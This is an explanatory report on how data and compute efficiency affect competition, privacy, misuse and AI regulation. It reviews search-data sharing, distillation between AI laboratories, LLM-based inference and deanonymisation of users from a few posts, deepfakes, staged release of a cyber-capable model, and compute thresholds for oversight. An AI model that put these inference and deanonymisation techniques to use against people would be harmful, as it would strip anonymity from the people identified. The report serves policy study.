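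Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing result speculative. It relies on strong assumptions about why click rates change and on an imprecise estimate of how users respond to relevance. When they assumed the strongest response their data allow, sharing had a larger effect, but still a minor one compared with removing the obstacles on the users' side. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

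### Where the two search studies agree and differ

Both studies find that click data improves results, with diminishing returns, and neither predicts that data sharing alone would make the market competitive. Klein and colleagues call it necessary but probably not sufficient, because Google also has its brand, its data centres and its payments for default positions. The studies differ on how much a smaller firm would gain from more data, partly because they examined very different companies. Bing is the second-largest search engine, and in Klein and colleagues' ratings its results for rare queries were clearly better than those of Cliqz. On a logarithmic curve, a firm many doublings of data behind Google has much more to gain than one only a few behind.

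Klein and colleagues measured search quality but not how users responded to it. They note that the three engines rank in the same order by quality and by market share in Germany, but this does not show that quality brings users, since an engine with more users also collects more data, which could improve its quality. Bing's market share also hardly moved after Microsoft added ChatGPT in 2023, which they take as a sign that a better algorithm is not enough without data. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests another explanation, which is that most Google users never try Bing and so would not learn that it had improved.

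In the 2020 model, data sharing is the most favourable case for a small firm because it works like an additive gain that goes only to the weaker side. If even that barely changes Bing's share, a general gain in data efficiency, which would also benefit Google, should change it less. The logarithmic curve also supports this, since a tenfold multiplicative gain adds the same amount to both engines' click-through rates and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The case is stronger for a very small entrant, since Klein and colleagues show that its search results would improve considerably. Neither study measured how many users that would attract.

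Effects that build up over years could be larger than those in either study. Klein and colleagues draw on a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. In this model, a challenger with little data pays more for each improvement and expects the leader to copy it quickly, so it may never enter. The leader then has less reason to innovate too. Hagiu and Wright's 2023 dynamic model distinguishes learning across many users from learning through one user's repeated visits. In their model, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve as well as its initial stock of data. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues leaves out such incentives to invest.

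### The duties on Google to share search data

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rival search engines anonymised search data since 7 March 2024. Google's first dataset had few buyers. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, as Rijo reported in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). That rule removed the rare queries, which Klein and colleagues found a small engine needs most.

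On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision that specifies which search data Google must share and includes AI chatbots with a search function among the recipients (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Sharing under the decision is due to start in January 2027. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that stands to receive the data, told a podcast that the outcome would depend on enforcement, because no outside auditor will check the costs and filters that Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

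In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally monopolised search, a US federal judge ordered remedies that included data sharing. Google has appealed to overturn the finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)), and the government has appealed for stricter remedies. They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

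### AI laboratories with less compute

Companies that build large language models are more often short of compute than of click data. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies in their position can make up for such a gap by using compute more efficiently. It starts from the same point that Pilz, Heim and Brown make, that a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new technique, so efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the weaker side much more.

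Inventing better methods probably does not meet this condition. A shortage of compute pushes a laboratory to be frugal and to take risks on unusual ideas, but richer rivals can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Some inventions, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, also save more compute at larger scales.

Copying does not clearly favour weaker competitors either. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But large laboratories also read their rivals' papers and hire their researchers, and a company that copies a method still needs months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not freed them from paying for research.

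Distillation is more one-sided, because the weaker laboratory benefits from a model that the stronger one paid to develop. It can also take little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into a smaller "student" model, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude. How much of the original model's performance the student keeps depends on the student's size and the task. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%.

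Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin and mixes measures, such as savings in tokens and in parameters. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, which takes further compute.

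In the 2020 model, a rival's outputs would count as an additive gain for the follower alone, like shared search data for a small search engine. Access to these outputs is less secure than access to shared search data, because no law obliges the leading laboratories to provide it. They could reserve their strongest models for their own use or for selected customers, leaving followers only older models to learn from.

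## Privacy, misuse and oversight when systems need less data

Firms that need less data for each task may still gather more of it. Tucker and colleagues describe how greater data efficiency could affect privacy by raising or lowering the marginal value of data. If marginal value rises, firms will pay more for data and collect kinds that were previously not worth the cost. Surveillance may then grow, although firms could also find it worthwhile to pay for collection methods that protect privacy. If marginal value falls, firms have less reason to build new collection systems but will probably keep running existing ones, because most of the cost lies in building them.

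On the error curves discussed earlier, improved data efficiency lowers the value of additional data for data-rich firms and can raise it for actors with very little data. Most new data collection would then come from newcomers, such as a small firm whose few thousand records had previously been too few to be useful.

Data markets and labelling work depend on whether data efficiency raises the marginal value of data. A rise makes firms readier to buy, sell and guard data, but it does not always lead them to collect more. Where a type of data was already worth gathering, the rise may only add to the seller's profit. Tucker and colleagues also suggest that firms needing fewer labels could afford to hire doctors or lawyers as labellers. Language model developers now pay experts for examples, but partly because their models still need so many.

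Tucker and colleagues expect firms to resist deletion more strongly as the total value of their data rises. This is more convincing for whole datasets than for single records. A firm that deletes one user's record loses only that record's marginal value for training, which falls after an additive gain in data efficiency if returns diminish. If f(d) is the value of a system trained on d examples, a firm ordered by a court to erase everything loses f(d) − f(0). A multiplicative gain, which makes d examples as useful as a·d, raises this loss to f(a·d) − f(0). An additive gain, which provides the equivalent of c examples from elsewhere, changes the loss to f(d + c) − f(c), which is smaller than the original if returns diminish throughout. But firms also use a person's record to make predictions about that person, and better systems make this use more valuable whatever happens to the record's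 value for training.

### What models infer from a few posts

Even if firms collect no more data than before, each record may reveal more. Tucker and colleagues give the example of using less data to predict whether a user is pregnant. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how few posts such an inference can rest on. They filtered an existing collection of Reddit comments, removing, among others, those in which people stated their age or sex outright. OpenAI's GPT-4o then had to infer each user's age and sex from the remaining 93,591 comments by 208 users. Their system turns a user's comments into a network of linked facts and cites the parts of the network behind each answer, so the researchers could trace answers back to particular posts.

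The system correctly inferred age for 80.8% of users, counting compatible age ranges as correct, and sex for 88.5%. The median answer cited 2.6% of a user's posts for age and 3.1% for sex, or about a dozen posts for a user with the average of 450. Given only the cited posts, the model still inferred the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts from the same user. Random guessing would do better than 7.5% for sex, so the model probably often gave no answer.

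A few posts can reveal a good deal, but the system had to search a user's whole history to find them. A firm with only a dozen random posts would learn little, so whoever holds the long history keeps an advantage. Deleting those few revealing posts also helps less than expected, because the remaining posts often gave away the same information. For 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, removing all the posts it cited lowered its success rate from 100% to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% after random removal.

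Finding out whether each record reveals more than it used to requires running an older method on the same records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, made this comparison for a related task, linking accounts that belong to the same person. They removed names and links from 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 candidate accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then tried to match the profiles to the accounts. With 99% of proposed matches correct, a method adapted from an earlier attack on anonymised Netflix ratings found 0.1% of the true matches, while a sequence of language models found 45.1%.

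Both methods used the same posts, so the improvement resembles the performance effect. Its size is less certain, because the older method needs structured data such as ratings, which puts it at a disadvantage with free text. The people in the test had also linked their two accounts publicly, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are probably easier to identify than most.

More data still helped the new method considerably. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' activity into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Rare details are especially revealing. This complicates Europe's requirement that Google share search data, because the rare queries that a small search engine most needs may also identify the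 people who typed them.

Neither study trained a model on the people concerned. The models had already learned the general knowledge they needed in pre-training, so someone with no training data can make the same inferences. Lermen and colleagues think the main change is cost, because a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. When they gave a model access to the web, it correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt.

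### Misuse and the offence-defence balance

Easier identification could help a stalker as much as an advertiser. Tucker and colleagues call data efficiency crucial in judging how far people could misuse a system, and their main example is the deepfake, a convincing fake video of a real person. If making one took thousands of hours of footage, only people who appear constantly on film could become targets. The system they cite, which its developers had first trained on many videos of other people, needed as few as 32 frames of the target, about a second of ordinary video. Lower data requirements thus increase the number of possible victims as well as attackers.

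More attackers may not mean more harm, because defenders gain better tools too. Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect depends on the offence-defence balance, on how quickly people adopt defences, and on whether attackers or defenders improve faster as data efficiency rises. For example, software that finds security flaws can help attackers exploit them or help developers repair them before release. If the flawed software is already in use, a repair protects only those who install it, so attackers can keep an advantage over slow adopters even when both sides have the same tool. Deepfakes are harder to counter because they don't rely on a flaw that developers can repair, and a detector helps only where a platform or viewer uses it.

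Developers can help defenders by giving them a capability before others get it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers this model only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted. Other customers can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. According to Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, an earlier version, Mythos 5, went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

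The head start may be short. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a safeguarded public version in less than three months. Other models also gain the capability. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and the restricted model before it, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells more widely, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Keeping that level of skill from attackers therefore depends on the safeguards on Anthropic's more widely sold models as well as on restricted access to Mythos. Monitoring for misuse also reduces privacy, since Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default.

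A head start may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very capable protein predictor, defenders may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

### Rare cases and human oversight

Data efficiency can also cause harm without any malicious user. Tucker and colleagues argue that small datasets are less likely to contain unusual cases, so developers may not train on these cases or notice in testing that a system fails on them. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 examples has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000, but is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100,000. A developer who needs only the smaller sample to reach a good average score may release the system too early. Tucker and colleagues recommend deliberately adding rare cases to the test data. However, data efficiency could also help with safety.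 Some safety methods train a model to predict whether people would approve of a system's behaviour, using human judgements, which are among the most expensive kinds of data. If such a model needed fewer judgements, developers could use it more widely, although it might also miss rare cases.

### The time between discovery and spread

Pilz and colleagues also used their compute version of the 2020 model to study how dangerous capabilities spread among three groups: large investors in compute, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups with very little. If a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, then as compute becomes cheaper and algorithms improve, large investors reach that level first, secondary actors later, and individuals last. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of the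 capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period, in which society can prepare.

If a leader spends k times as much on compute as a follower, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, the follower reaches the same capability log k / log r years after the leader. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 6.6 years behind if costs halve every year and two years behind if they fall tenfold. Faster progress in efficiency therefore leaves less time to prepare before followers gain a capability, even though the leader stays ahead.

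The same formula applies to data if the gain in data efficiency is multiplicative. Additive gains can shorten the interval much more. Once a freely available pre-trained model can substitute for all the examples a capability requires, everyone who can run the model gets the capability at the same time, however little data they have.

Pilz and colleagues start from three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax. One is that each actor's investment stays constant, but leaders have raised theirs quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If followers cannot keep up, the leader gets further ahead and the critical period lengthens. Another assumption is that all actors benefit equally from new methods.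 If leaders keep their methods secret, the period also lengthens.

Dropping the third assumption, that actors can use only models they have trained themselves, can shorten the critical period instead. A developer that publishes a model's parameters ends the period at once for anyone able to run the model, and nobody can reverse the decision. Stealing the parameters would have a similar effect for the thief, and distillation gives followers part of the capability. Developers that offer a model only through their own servers keep control of who uses it and for what.

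The period may also be shorter than it looks because developers do not always notice what their models can do. Some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after release, when malicious users already have access. Such capabilities also need not appear first in the largest models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold needed only about 10^20 operations, three orders of magnitude fewer than GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small specialised model of this kind could help someone develop a biological weapon.

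Their proposals follow the order in which actors reach a capability. Governments should first oversee the large investors, requiring them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Cloud providers could check the identity of large customers and shut down models that are causing harm. Governments could then use the critical period to build defences, if necessary by paying leading developers to make them. They could also use it to control other things that an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Meanwhile, developers should share their models' parameters only with responsible researchers.

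Some defences would be intrusive. For instance, protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages. If a capability strongly favours attackers, or if developers cannot control the model itself, Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting development or coordinating a pause. They expect a long pause to become harder to maintain, because the access effect keeps increasing the number of actors who could break it.

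### Rules based on compute and data

Overseeing the largest training runs requires a definition of "large", commonly a threshold on the number of operations used in training. The danger comes from a model's performance, however, and as efficiency improves, developers can build more capable models without crossing the threshold.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that a threshold at that level alone could miss powerful models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology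 site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

Lowering the threshold once would not be enough if efficiency keeps improving. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute they require. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, progress would offset the cut from 10^26 to 10^25 within a year. At the ends of the range Epoch AI considers plausible, this would take a little over three years if the compute required fell twofold a year, and seven months if it fell 50-fold.

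Some proposals for international agreements also depend on monitoring compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the strongest may have used more compute. In Nesov's example, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations would still take 10^26 after a threefold gain in efficiency. A compute threshold can therefore remain useful for a time, but needs regular revision and evidence about how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

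Regulators could instead set limits on what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss does not become outdated when training gets more efficient, because loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used. But, as Kaplan notes, pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would miss progress made there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

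Rules could also limit access to hazardous biological datasets, which might stop someone from training a small specialised model that compute thresholds would miss. How well this would work as data efficiency improves depends on whether the gains are multiplicative or additive. A multiplicative gain does not help an actor with no data, because a·0 is still 0, but it makes even a small leak more useful. An additive gain gives the same actor the equivalent of c examples, perhaps from a general model that learned related biology elsewhere. The restriction would work best where the transfer gap is large, so that general pre-training cannot replace the missing data. It would also keep the data from people who develop vaccines and treatments, unless they had a way to apply for access, as security teams do for Mythos.
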